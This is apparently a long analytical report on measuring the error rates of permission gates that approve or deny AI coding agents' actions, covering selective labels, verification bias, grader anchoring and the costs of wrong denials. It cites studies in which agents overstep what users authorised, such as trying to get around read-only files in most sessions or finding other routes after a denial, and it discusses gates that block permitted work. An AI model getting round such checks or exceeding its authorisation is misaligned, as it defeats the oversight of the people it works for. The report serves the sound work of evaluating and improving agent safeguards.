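Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when the 7% can validly be applied to all deletions. The approvers must differ in strictness, cases must reach them independently of unrecorded risk, and unrecorded facts that make the choice of approver matter more must not also be linked to harm. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind an exact answer overly strong. For gates, the last assumption is usually false, because two approvers tend to agree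 on plainly safe and plainly terrible actions and differ on those in between.

### Worst-case bounds

An operator who can't assume any of this can still work out the lowest and highest possible rates of harm. Suppose 1,000 actions reach a gate, which approves 990 and denies 10, and 5 of the approved actions do harm. If the gate had approved everything, 5 actions would have done harm if all 10 denied actions were harmless, and 15 if all 10 were harmful. The rate is therefore between 0.5% and 1.5%.

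In general, with n actions, d denials and h harmful approvals, the rate lies between

h/n and (h + d)/n.

The width of the range is d/n, the share of actions the gate denies. With 1,000 actions and 5 harmful approvals, the range widens quickly as the gate denies more of them.

| Denied | Lowest possible harm rate | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
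| 100 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 30.5% |

More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges, and even a narrow range doesn't show whether the gate's denials are right. If a gate rarely denies anything, we can estimate closely how dangerous the traffic is, but its denials are as uncertain as those of a gate that denies often. In the first row, anywhere from none to all of the 10 denials could have been wrong.

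Assumptions make the range narrower. Take the row with 100 denials, where 0.56% of the approved actions did harm.

| What the operator assumes or does | Harm rate if everything had been approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5–10.5% |
| Denied actions do harm at least as often as approved ones | 0.6–10.5% |
| They also do harm at most ten times as often | 0.6–1.1% |
| They do harm exactly as often | 0.6% |
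| Releases 20 of the 100 at random, and 2 do harm | 0.7–3.4%, with 95% confidence |

Assuming that the gate does no worse than chance barely narrows the possible range of the harm rate among denied actions. Assuming that this rate is at most ten times the rate among approved actions narrows the range a lot, but the operator needs a reason for choosing ten. Assuming that the two rates are equal gives a single figure that is almost certainly too low, since the gate denied those actions because they looked dangerous. Releasing 20 denied actions gives a wider range than these bolder assumptions do, but it doesn't rely on them, and two of the released actions were harmful.

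Having several approvers can help here too. If cases reach them at random, the true rate must fall within every approver's range, so the operator can keep only the part the ranges share. Chen and colleagues derive tight limits of this kind. These limits help most when one approver is lenient about remote deletions and another about force-pushes, because the operator can use the narrower range for each kind of action.

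Other researchers fill the gap with outside knowledge. Kozodoi and colleagues combine the repayment records of accepted borrowers with prior estimates of risk among refused ones, and their results suggest that using the combined data to set the acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8%. Chen and colleagues describe another approach, which treats a case as bad if many deciders consistently reject it. This would be a poor way to audit a gate, because it assumes that the denials deciders agree on are right.

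The theory has moved from measuring error rates to comparing rules. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study rules judged on accuracy for two groups and fairness between them. They get an exact answer if outcomes are missing at random once the recorded facts are taken into account, and every kind of case had some chance of being observed. Without those assumptions they get a range, but for some measures of accuracy and fairness they can still test whether an existing rule could be among the best available. If it fails, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

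The same reasoning applies to a gate. If it approves a kind of command that does harm in 60 of 100 cases, denying that kind would reduce its errors, no matter how many of its existing denials are wrong. An operator can therefore sometimes improve a gate without knowing its error rate. But this only works for mistaken approvals. To show that the gate should approve more actions, the operator needs evidence about the ones it denies.

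### Actions that leave no good option

For some actions, such as an instant payment to an unknown account or the publication of customers' records, that evidence can't be gathered at an acceptable risk. Every sensible approver denies them, so there are no lenient decisions to learn from. Nobody can reverse them, so neither release nor shadow mode is acceptable, and a sandbox would show only that the agent tried to connect to an outside service. The operator can rely only on the widest bounds and on expert opinion.

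Doctors face this problem after a cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates the patients whose outcome is certain from the rest. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened and treats those guesses as imperfect. An operator could similarly report irreversible denials separately, so that guesses about payments don't get mixed with observed outcomes for branches.

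Data could settle the dispute for actions that an operator can reverse or copy. Random release is unnecessary if safer methods give the same answer, and sometimes they do. For the two gates they couldn't evaluate from their log, Zhao and colleagues restored saved sandbox states and reran only the runs in which each gate would have blocked something. They predicted harm in 27.9% of runs under one gate and 15.8% under the other, and live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%. But the live tests also took place in a sandbox, with no colleagues or outside services that the reruns could have failed to reproduce.

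A fair trial would use real denials of actions that can be undone, such as deletions on a server that keeps copies. Before releasing 300 of them at random, the operator would record what a replay and an expert each predict. If at least a few dozen releases prove harmful and the replays predicted all of the harm, the operator has good reason to stop releasing that kind of action and rely on replay. If the replays miss much of the harm, the operator will have to choose between continuing to release some actions and not knowing how many denials are wrong. The trial would also measure how much work people lost before someone restored it, the figure opponents of release most need and don't yet have from its supporters.

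## Who decides what the right answer was?

The trial of 300 released deletions would measure how many did harm, but somebody has to decide what counts as harm. If a deletion removes a branch that a colleague had abandoned but would rather have kept, reviewers will disagree about whether to record a loss.

A gate's error rate is how often its verdicts differ from the labels, which are the answers somebody has recorded as right. Changing the labels can therefore change the error rate even if the verdicts stay the same. Labels for an agent's actions come from five main sources.

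| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's click | Whether the user approved the action when asked | Many users approve by reflex |
| A later override | Whether the user reversed a denial | Covers only denials that the user noticed and cared about |
| An expert | Whether the action fits the request and the policy | Slow, and experts disagree when the rules are vague |
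| A model grader | The same, for thousands of actions | May repeat the gate's mistakes |
| Observed damage | What the action changed | Doesn't show whether the user had permitted it |

Users' approve and deny clicks take no extra work to collect, but they are weak labels. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and mostly chose to be asked. In that group, 148 overreaching actions ran, and participants had approved 133 of them. An operator who used clicks as labels would record those 133 approvals as right, but they were wrong by Yan's answer key.

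People who understand the prompt and approve an extra action have arguably authorised it, so their click changes the right answer instead of being evidence of it. A click made by reflex neither authorises the action nor shows whether approving it was right. When a person approves or denies the agent's actions, the click is also the decision under review, so using it as the label would show no errors.

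An operator also can't apply one user's decision to approve or deny an action to everybody else. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which 203 people said what data a future assistant could share with which apps. Few requests got the same answer from everyone, and the same person might let the assistant share their location with one app but not another.

OpenAI says Codex users can open a list of up to ten recent denials and override one by approving it for a single retry, which the reviewer may still deny. Users have little reason to open the list if the agent has already found another route, so overrides probably miss many wrong denials. An override can also supply permission that was missing before. If a user asks vaguely for a cleanup and the gate denies a remote deletion, the user's later approval authorises the deletion, but the denial may still have been right when the gate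 made it.

### Was it authorised, and did it do harm?

An action has to be both authorised and harmless, but it can pass one test and fail the other. If a user explicitly asks for a force-push that overwrites a colleague's commits, the action is authorised but harmful.

Suppose a gate approves 1,000 actions and experts label each one by both standards.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 970 | 4 |
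| Not authorised | 20 | 6 |

The gate made 26 wrong approvals if "wrong" means the action was unauthorised, 10 if it means harmful, 30 if it means either, and 6 if it means both. The highest count is five times the lowest, even though there is no disagreement about which actions were unauthorised or harmful.

Researchers use different definitions. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorised and either changes something or reads sensitive data, even if it causes no damage. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, discussed below, counts only serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

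Labels for whether an action was harmful are a poor substitute for labels for whether it was authorised. A refund, for example, looks equally safe before and after a manager withdraws permission for it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* tested several gates, including Qwen3Guard, a model that checks text against a fixed list of unsafe content. Qwen3Guard approved all 80 permitted requests, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

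Authorisation can also depend on something nobody wrote down. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three models coding tasks that required changes to a read-only file. The models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of every 100 sessions. A read-only setting may be a deliberate restriction or a fault, so it is unclear how many of those attempts were overreach. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing read-only files, two of the models stopped entirely. The third, Kimi K3, still tried in 13 of every 100 sessions, which are much easier to label because the rule was explicit.

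In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

If the grader, like the classifier, reads "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, they will label the force-push as authorised and the miss won't be counted as an error. Asking the grader only whether the action was dangerous doesn't help, because the classifier already got that right. The grader needs a separate question about whether the user consented, and a written rule for answering it.

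### The labels behind the companies' figures

Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. They present this as a measure of usability, and it shows that the reviewer would seldom stop people who want to carry on. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewer makes the right decisions, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. They also warn that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

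Imagine 1,000 requests that users approved, ten of which should have been denied. If the reviewer approves 991 and denies nine, its approval rate is 99.1%, whichever nine it denies. If all nine are among the ten bad requests, it has made one mistake. If none are, it has made 19 mistakes (nine wrong denials and ten wrong approvals).

Trębacz and colleagues test safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contains few dangerous requests. The reviewer denied 99.3% of attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. It denied 90.2% when other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, were included. According to a footnote, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and researchers often agreed. If the researchers are right, many of these misses are errors in the labels.

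Anthropic calculated its 0.4% rate of wrong denials by treating all 10,000 real tool calls as harmless, so all 40 or so blocked calls count as mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 calls was dangerous, about eight of the denials would have been right, and the rate would fall to 0.32%. The assumption therefore hardly affects the error rate, but without it the share of denials that were right would rise from zero to 20%.

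A more serious problem with the 17% rate of wrong approvals is that its 52 overeager actions include only overreach that somebody noticed, at the time or afterwards.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. A hospital that tests a new scan for cancer usually does a biopsy, the definitive check, on patients whose scan looks abnormal and on few of the others. Cancers that the scan missed therefore rarely enter the data. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the scan look better at finding disease than it is, and worse at identifying healthy people. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976–1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

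*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction proposed by Begg and Greenes. It takes the share of verified patients with a given test result who have the disease and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. For a gate, a denial corresponds to an abnormal scan, and expert review corresponds to a biopsy.

Suppose a gate denies 100 actions and approves 9,900. Experts check half of the denials but only a tenth of the approvals.

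| | Denied | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 9,900 |
| Checked by experts | 50 | 990 |
| Dangerous among those checked | 30 | 3 |
| Estimated dangerous actions in total | 60 | 30 |

Among the checked actions, the gate caught 30 of 33 dangerous ones, or 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size. If the gate denied D actions, and experts checked d of them and found x dangerous, and if A, a and y are the same three numbers for approvals, then

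share caught = (D × x/d) / (D × x/d + A × y/a).

After the correction, the gate catches 60/(60 + 30), or 67%, of dangerous actions, so it misses 33% rather than 9%. The rate of wrong denials falls from 2% among the checked actions (20 of 1,007 harmless ones) to 0.4% after the correction (40 of 9,910). The method works like the weighting for random release, but uses the chance that an expert checks an action instead of the chance that the gate releases it.

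The correction requires that dangerous approvals be just as likely to be checked as safe ones. A random sample of approvals meets this condition, but a set drawn from complaints doesn't.

Even with a random sample, the answer depends heavily on a few cases. If the experts had found one dangerous approval instead of three, the corrected figure would be 86%, and if they had found none it would be 100%. Finding three in a sample of 990 is compatible with a total of about 6 to 87 dangerous approvals, so the gate could be catching between 41% and 91% of dangerous actions.

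Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a published study which reported that, after correction for verification bias, a cervical cancer test detected 100% of cases. The study had found no missed cases among the patients it checked, and one missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 patients that verified a tenth of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

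The correction doesn't work for Anthropic's 52 cases, because actions were included based on whether people noticed them, not on the classifier's verdict. Nobody knows how likely an employee was to notice each one. If the classifier misses the same share of unnoticed overreach, 17% is still a fair estimate of its miss rate. But the test with 1,053 hired testers suggests it misses a larger share, since the classifier allowed 4% of the dangerous commands that testers refused and 12% of those they approved. Counting only the commands that testers refused would have lowered its measured miss rate in that test from 11% to 4%.

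An operator can introduce a similar error by checking approvals and denials in different ways, which medical researchers call differential verification. Suppose experts study every denial carefully, while approvals count as right unless somebody complains. If the gate approves a dangerous action and nobody complains, the operator counts it as a harmless action correctly allowed. This makes the gate look better than it is both at stopping dangerous actions and at allowing harmless ones.

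### Real sessions under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from its two modes and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Labels and selection also affect this comparison. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded them on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of harm, where 0 meant a reversible change on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

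The two percentages count harm of severity 7 or more, and Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. Grading harm and consent separately is a good design because damage the user ordered doesn't count against the gate.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose that in each mode, 10 sessions per 100,000 cause serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flags all of them. If it flags 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions per 100,000, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes are equally safe. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the pipeline also flags dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked. The comparison could also be unfair to auto mode because its sessions run longer without interruption, which leaves more chances for harm.

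Users also chose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, manual mode gets more of the sessions in which somebody could delete live data. But people who choose manual approval may be more careful, which would lower manual mode's figure.

The grader also has to judge consent, which is where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Any harmful action that ran in auto mode had either skipped the classifier or been allowed by it. If the classifier allowed a force-push because it misread the user's request, a grader that misreads the request in the same way will record the harm as requested, and the session won't count towards the 2.4%. Manual sessions don't go through the classifier, so a grader that shares its mistakes would favour auto mode.

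Anthropic's gap is more than twofold, which is some evidence for auto mode, but differences in flagging and in the work itself could produce a gap that large. Assigning sessions to modes at random would remove the effect of users' choices. Grading a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, would remove the effect of the flags.

### Graders who see the earlier verdict

A gate's log usually contains its verdict and often its reasons. An operator who gives a model grader the whole log reveals the gate's decision, and two papers from 2026 show how much this can matter.

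In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether an agent had completed its task. The models could run code, query databases and inspect files to check. The researchers then added a false note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had got right without it, depending on the model and the tasks. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the run as a failure, deferring to the supposed expert.

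Telling a grader to look harder may not help, because in the two Claude models, 67–75% of these reversals came after the model had investigated and reached the right conclusion. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of its own mistakes that the note led the model to correct, from 30% to 12%.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that an earlier score can have this effect even when it appears only as a line of background data. Seven of the eight models they tested gave the same text lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low earlier score and said that the text was a revision. They also used 441 human-labeled cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had misclassified 222 of them.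 GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it did not see the older model's label and 11.3% when it did. In another group, where the older model had been right, GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct answers to match a wrong label it was shown.

A warning to disregard the earlier result helped with the messaging cases but not in a separate test on numerical scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the earlier result out of the prompt.

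Both papers used earlier verdicts that were false or had nothing to do with the quality of the work. Because a gate's verdicts are mostly right, a grader who sees them might be more accurate overall. But grading is meant to find the gate's mistakes, and in those cases the grader would see a wrong verdict.

### How often do experts agree?

If experts can't agree on the right answer, a gate's error rate partly reflects which expert the operator asked. The percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading when nearly all actions are harmless. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of actions at random will agree on 98% of them. Researchers therefore use measures such as kappa, which subtract the agreement expected by chance:

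κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two reviewers who flag at random would score 0.

Studies of agents' actions cover almost the whole range. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, three security experts had the policy and the evidence of permission in writing, and all agreed on 186 of 200 cases. The raters in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) judged which parts of an agent's context were a valid basis for its choice of tool or argument. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three people marked the points where somebody should have interrupted a coding agent.

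| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Operation, Different Permission* | Whether written permission covered an operation | 0.91 |
| Qu and colleagues | Whether an agent exceeded a harmless request | 0.73 |
| *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* | Whether a piece of context was an invalid basis for a choice | 0.63 |
| Modgil | When to interrupt an agent | 0.05 |

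Modgil's study is small, with a single run of 56 actions. The three raters flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and they never all flagged the same one. When to interrupt a struggling agent is also a vaguer question than whether a user permitted a command. The table suggests that raters agree more when they have a written rule to apply, though the studies differ in other ways too.

Lim and Neo show how one unclear rule can change a result. To check their model grader, a person judged 30 cases, ten for each of three behaviours, without seeing the grader's verdicts. For two behaviours, the person and the grader agreed on every case the person could decide. For the third, editing files when the user had only asked a question, they disagreed on three of the ten cases. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the person allowed, but the written rule counted any edit. By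 the person's labels, only 55% of the grader's findings of this behaviour would be right, after weighting the sample to match all the sessions. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule, under which the grader was right in all three cases.

### A labelling design that avoids these faults

An operator can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to collect labels before looking at any results:

1. Draw random samples from both approvals and denials, and record each action's chance of selection.
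2. Cut each record off at the moment of the call, and remove the gate's verdict, its reasons and everything that happened later.
3. Give raters the user's request, the policy then in force and any evidence of permission, with written rules for borderline cases such as edits to comments.
4. Have two people label authorisation separately, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. Ask different people to label harm, using a replay where one exists, so that visible damage doesn't affect the answer about permission.
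5. Calculate how often the raters agree before a third person settles their disagreements.
6. Weight the labels by the chance of selection, and publish separate error rates for authorisation and for harm.

A model can label many more actions than people can, provided that people independently check a sample of its labels. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that developers write for coding agents, an automated classifier looked for rules that a built-in control could enforce. Two people then labeled 180 items without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's. After they settled their differences, the weighted results showed that only 35% of the matches the classifier reported were correct.

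The written rules should go to the raters, not into the agent's prompt. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code never overstepped in a set of scenarios when the prompts spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that text. An operator who adds the text to make labelling easier is no longer measuring how the agent behaves without it.

Wrong approvals are so rare that a simple random sample of approvals would waste most of the raters' time. Raters could find them faster by focusing on actions that the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, a fast filter, flags and the second stage approves. In the earlier 1-in-1,000 example, there are about 8,100 such actions. Anthropic's March error rates imply that about 10 of the 17 wrong approvals are among them, or one in 780. Only about one in 14,000 of the other 91,400 approvals is wrong.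 An operator could have a model label all 8,100 and ask people to check every action it marks as wrong, along with a random sample of the rest. People would still need to check a smaller random sample of the 91,400, because that is the only way to find dangerous actions that the fast filter did not flag.

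## What happens after a denial, and what it costs

Labels for single actions don't show how much harm a denial did, because that depends on what the agent does next. It may try again, find another way, ask the user or stop, and the task may be finished on time, finished late or abandoned. People who evaluate gates therefore disagree about whether to judge the single action or the whole run.

One argument for judging the whole run is that harmless-looking steps can add up to harm. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting when agents will break a rule, gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an email. Each step looks safe alone, but if the document contains passwords, the two together are a leak. A reviewer who graded the two approvals separately could mark both as right.

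Missing a single rule-breaking action can also make a whole run fail. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customer-service agents with a second model call that checked each action. In the online-shop tasks, the check stopped 94% of the rule-breaking actions that one agent proposed, yet fewer than 1% of its runs finished the task without breaking a rule. Part of the gap arises because an agent can propose several such actions in one run. If it proposes ten, a check with a 94% chance of stopping each one will still let at least one through in 46% of runs. The agents used small open models, and stronger ones would probably propose fewer rule-breaking actions.

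One reason to judge single actions rather than whole runs is timing. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of how early monitors raise the alarm, criticizes step-by-step checks for missing accumulating risk, but it also notes that verdicts on whole runs usually come too late for anyone to intervene. Another reason is that the gate controls only its own decisions, so if an agent gives up too easily after a sound denial, the agent may need fixing more than the gate does. Judging whole runs also provides less data, since 100,000 actions at 100 per run make only 1,000 runs.

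### What the agent does next

*AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can access, treats denials as part of normal operation. A denied agent can ask the user for the missing permission, or skip the resource and suggest a workaround.

In OpenAI's snapshot, four of the seven denials led to a safer path and three led to a question for the user, though Trębacz and colleagues warn that these ratios depend on the use and the settings. They also report that Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of the denials in OpenAI's internal use.

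The wording of a denial may affect what the agent tries next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software that connects a model to its tools, warns that a message that says only "denied" invites retries and workarounds. A longer message can say who or what refused the action and that it did not run. But the guide lists it as an open question whether models will retry the same action in different words.

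Both companies limit how many denials an agent can get before it is stopped or handed to a person. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI, Codex aborts its current turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, and anything other than a denial resets the consecutive count. These limits stop loops but also prevent the agent from trying other alternatives, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* treats the right number as an open question. Results from Sah and colleagues give some support for a low limit. In 28 runs, the check rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs completed its task.

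### When is a wrong denial cheap?

Anthropic argues that a wrong denial "costs a single retry", because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another path. If the gate wrongly denies 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a long run with 100 such actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong denial. A third of these runs would fail needlessly if every wrong denial ended the run, but if the agent only has to retry once after each, the user may never notice.

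There is some evidence for this even with weak models. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, agents completed the task in 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither. The completion rate was much lower, at 7.7%, in runs with both. Harder tasks may have caused both the errors and the failures, so these differences don't isolate the effect of a rejection.

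The argument is weaker when the agent has no easy alternative. In *Permission Denied* (2026), Davidovich, Amar and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with limited network access, read-only system folders and no administrator rights, which are common restrictions in companies. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution.

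The agents seldom gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, about 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful runs used 26% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In one task, building a compiler, the success rate stayed at 84% but the median cost of a run nearly tripled. Davidovich and colleagues read the restricted runs of that task and one other, and traced almost all the added cost to agents building workarounds, such as compiling blocked tools from source. But these agents got unexplained system errors, so denials that come with reasons may add less cost. Task completion also fell under the predictive gates tested earlier in a sandbox.

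An agent with no good option may also do something worse. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded runs at a risky moment and asked 20 models for the next action. When there was a safe way to do what the user had asked, the leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases. When there wasn't, they did so in 27–40%, although their most common response was to propose an alternative. The test didn't involve denials, but an agent is in a similar position when a denial blocks its only workable way to do the task.

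Nobody is available to approve actions during an unattended run. Anthropic explains that Claude Code ends the process if such a run reaches the denial limit. A task that starts at midnight can therefore stop ten minutes later without the user finding out until morning. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, even an unattended run with permission checks skipped denies the few actions that would still need a person's answer.

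Three wrong denials in a row can be more likely than a 0.4% error rate suggests, because an agent often follows a denied command with a similar one, and the gate may deny it for the same reason. If errors were independent at that rate, any three given actions would all be denied about once in 16 million tries. The error rate can also be much higher. In the stress test of ambiguous requests, auto mode's classifier denied 32% of the authorised actions it judged. At that rate, three in a row would happen about 3% of the time even if the errors were independent.

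### Three continuations of the branch case

If the gate denies the agent's command to delete old remote branches, that denial may look quite different by the end of the run.

| What follows | The denial as an action | The denial's effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| The user meant only local branches. The agent deletes those and finishes. | Right | Protects the remote branches and costs a few seconds |
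| The user meant only local branches, but the agent is working overnight. It stops to ask, nobody answers, and the team misses its morning release. | Right | Protects the remote branches and costs a night's work |
| The user meant the remote branches, which are all dead. The agent asks, and while answering, the user notices that it is about to build the release from the wrong version. | Wrong | Costs a minute and prevents a later mistake |

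The gate had the same information in the first two cases, so an incident reviewer should give both denials the same grade. An operator assessing the consequences has to treat them differently, and may decide to change how the agent handles unanswered questions instead of changing the gate. In the third case, the wrong denial helps the run only by luck, so it should still count as wrong.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may also reach a blocked outcome by another route. An operator therefore has to check at the end of the run whether the denial prevented that outcome.

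### Turning recorded approvals into refusals

Recorded runs provide an easy way to estimate the drawbacks of denying more actions. In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 600 office tasks, such as preparing a batch of vendor payments without issuing any. One of their gates compared each action with the user's original request, then allowed it, denied it or asked for confirmation. No user was present, so software approved every confirmation request.

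The researchers then asked what would have happened if the user had refused every time. In the finished records, they replaced the result of each confirmed action with a refusal, left everything else unchanged and recalculated how many tasks were complete. Completion fell by at most 1.1 percentage points in five of the six model set-ups. In the sixth, which used only GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell by 5.8 points, from 93.5% to 87.8%, because more of the confirmations were for steps the task required.

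The calculation leaves out replanning because nobody reran the agents. A live agent might have found another way to do a refused step, so Xu and colleagues call their completion figures a lower bound. If replanning were the only omission, refusals would prevent fewer tasks from being completed than the replay suggests.

The replay can also be wrong in the other direction, because it leaves later actions in place even if they depended on a refused one. Suppose the user refuses an optional check of a supplier's record, and the agent had used the result to draft the payments. The replay still counts the draft as done, although a live agent might have been unable to write it. The size of this error is unknown, so the lower bound isn't guaranteed.

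Leaving out replanning may also make refusal look safer than it is. In the replay, unauthorised actions occurred in no more than 0.1% of tasks, but a live agent might have responded to a refusal by trying something else the user hadn't allowed. In the sandbox test for *AGENT-RISK*, live agents did more harm than was estimated by assuming that each run ended at its first refusal.

Confirmations also made up only 1–3% of the gate's verdicts, so the replay provides little evidence about a gate that denies a lot. Xu and colleagues ran such a gate live. Each agent could narrow the permissions it passed to the next, and the agents narrowed them too far. With Qwen3.7 Plus, the gate blocked 54.5% of attempts at required steps, and task completion fell from 94.9% to 65.6%.

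That is a large loss, but smaller than you would expect from the number of blocked attempts. A task had about four required steps on average. If agents had attempted each step only once and the blocks had fallen at random, fewer than 4% of tasks would have been completed. So either the agents completed many blocked steps on a later attempt, or a few stuck runs produced a large share of the blocks. In both cases, the number of denied actions is not a reliable measure of how many runs failed.

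### Users who loosen their settings

Some of the harm from denials appears only in later sessions, when users are tired of interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch Codex to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits, or write rules that allow too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Python can run almost anything, so this rule removes most of the protection.

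Anthropic published figures for Claude Code's users in its August announcement:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad.
- 62% had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
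- 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

These figures show how common loose settings are, but not how many users chose them out of frustration. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, and doesn't report how many of the sessions ran in one. Most of the friction came from permission prompts, not denials. But Claude Code brings the prompts back when an agent reaches the denial limit, so a gate that wrongly denies many actions could have a similar effect.

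A stricter gate can therefore leave users less protected. Suppose a gate stops 83% of the dangerous actions it reviews, and dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions. If a quarter of sessions bypass the gate, it stops 62% of dangerous actions overall. If a stricter version stops 90% but annoys enough users that a third of sessions bypass it, the overall figure falls to 60%. An operator who tests only the actions that reach the gate would conclude that the stricter version is better.

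### Denying harmless actions on purpose

An operator could find out which unit to use by denying a small random share of actions that the gate would have approved. This is much safer than releasing denied actions, because it mostly just delays work. Users should agree to it beforehand, and the operator should leave out live systems, where stopping halfway through a change could do damage.

The actions to deny are those that resemble the gate's real mistakes. With Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the operator could choose from actions that the fast filter flags but the second stage approves. The operator would randomly assign each run zero, one or three extra denials, then compare how many tasks the agents finished, how long they took and what harm had occurred by the end. Detecting a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 85% would take about 700 runs in each group.

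If a wrong denial does about the same harm wherever it occurs, and three do about three times as much harm as one, the operator can evaluate actions individually, multiply the number of wrong denials by their average harm, and use the result when setting the gate's threshold. If most denials do no harm but a few ruin a whole night's work, the average will hide those few, so the operator should judge whole runs and report unattended ones separately.

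To measure the benefit of right denials, the operator would need a separate test with dangerous actions planted in a sandbox. The operator would let the agent continue after each denial, then compare the harm at the end with the harm in runs without a gate. If the gate stops 90 of 100 planted actions but prevents harm in only 60 of the runs, counting denials overstates its benefit by half. To measure whether a stricter gate leads more users to turn it off, the operator would have to randomly assign users to a stricter or looser gate for several weeks and record how many in each group do so.

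## Adjusting the gate over time

Once an operator knows roughly how much damage a wrong denial does, they can decide how cautious to make the gate. If the gate gives each action a probability of harm, the operator has to choose the threshold above which it denies. That choice depends on the damage done by a wrong denial and by a wrong approval.

### Where to put the threshold

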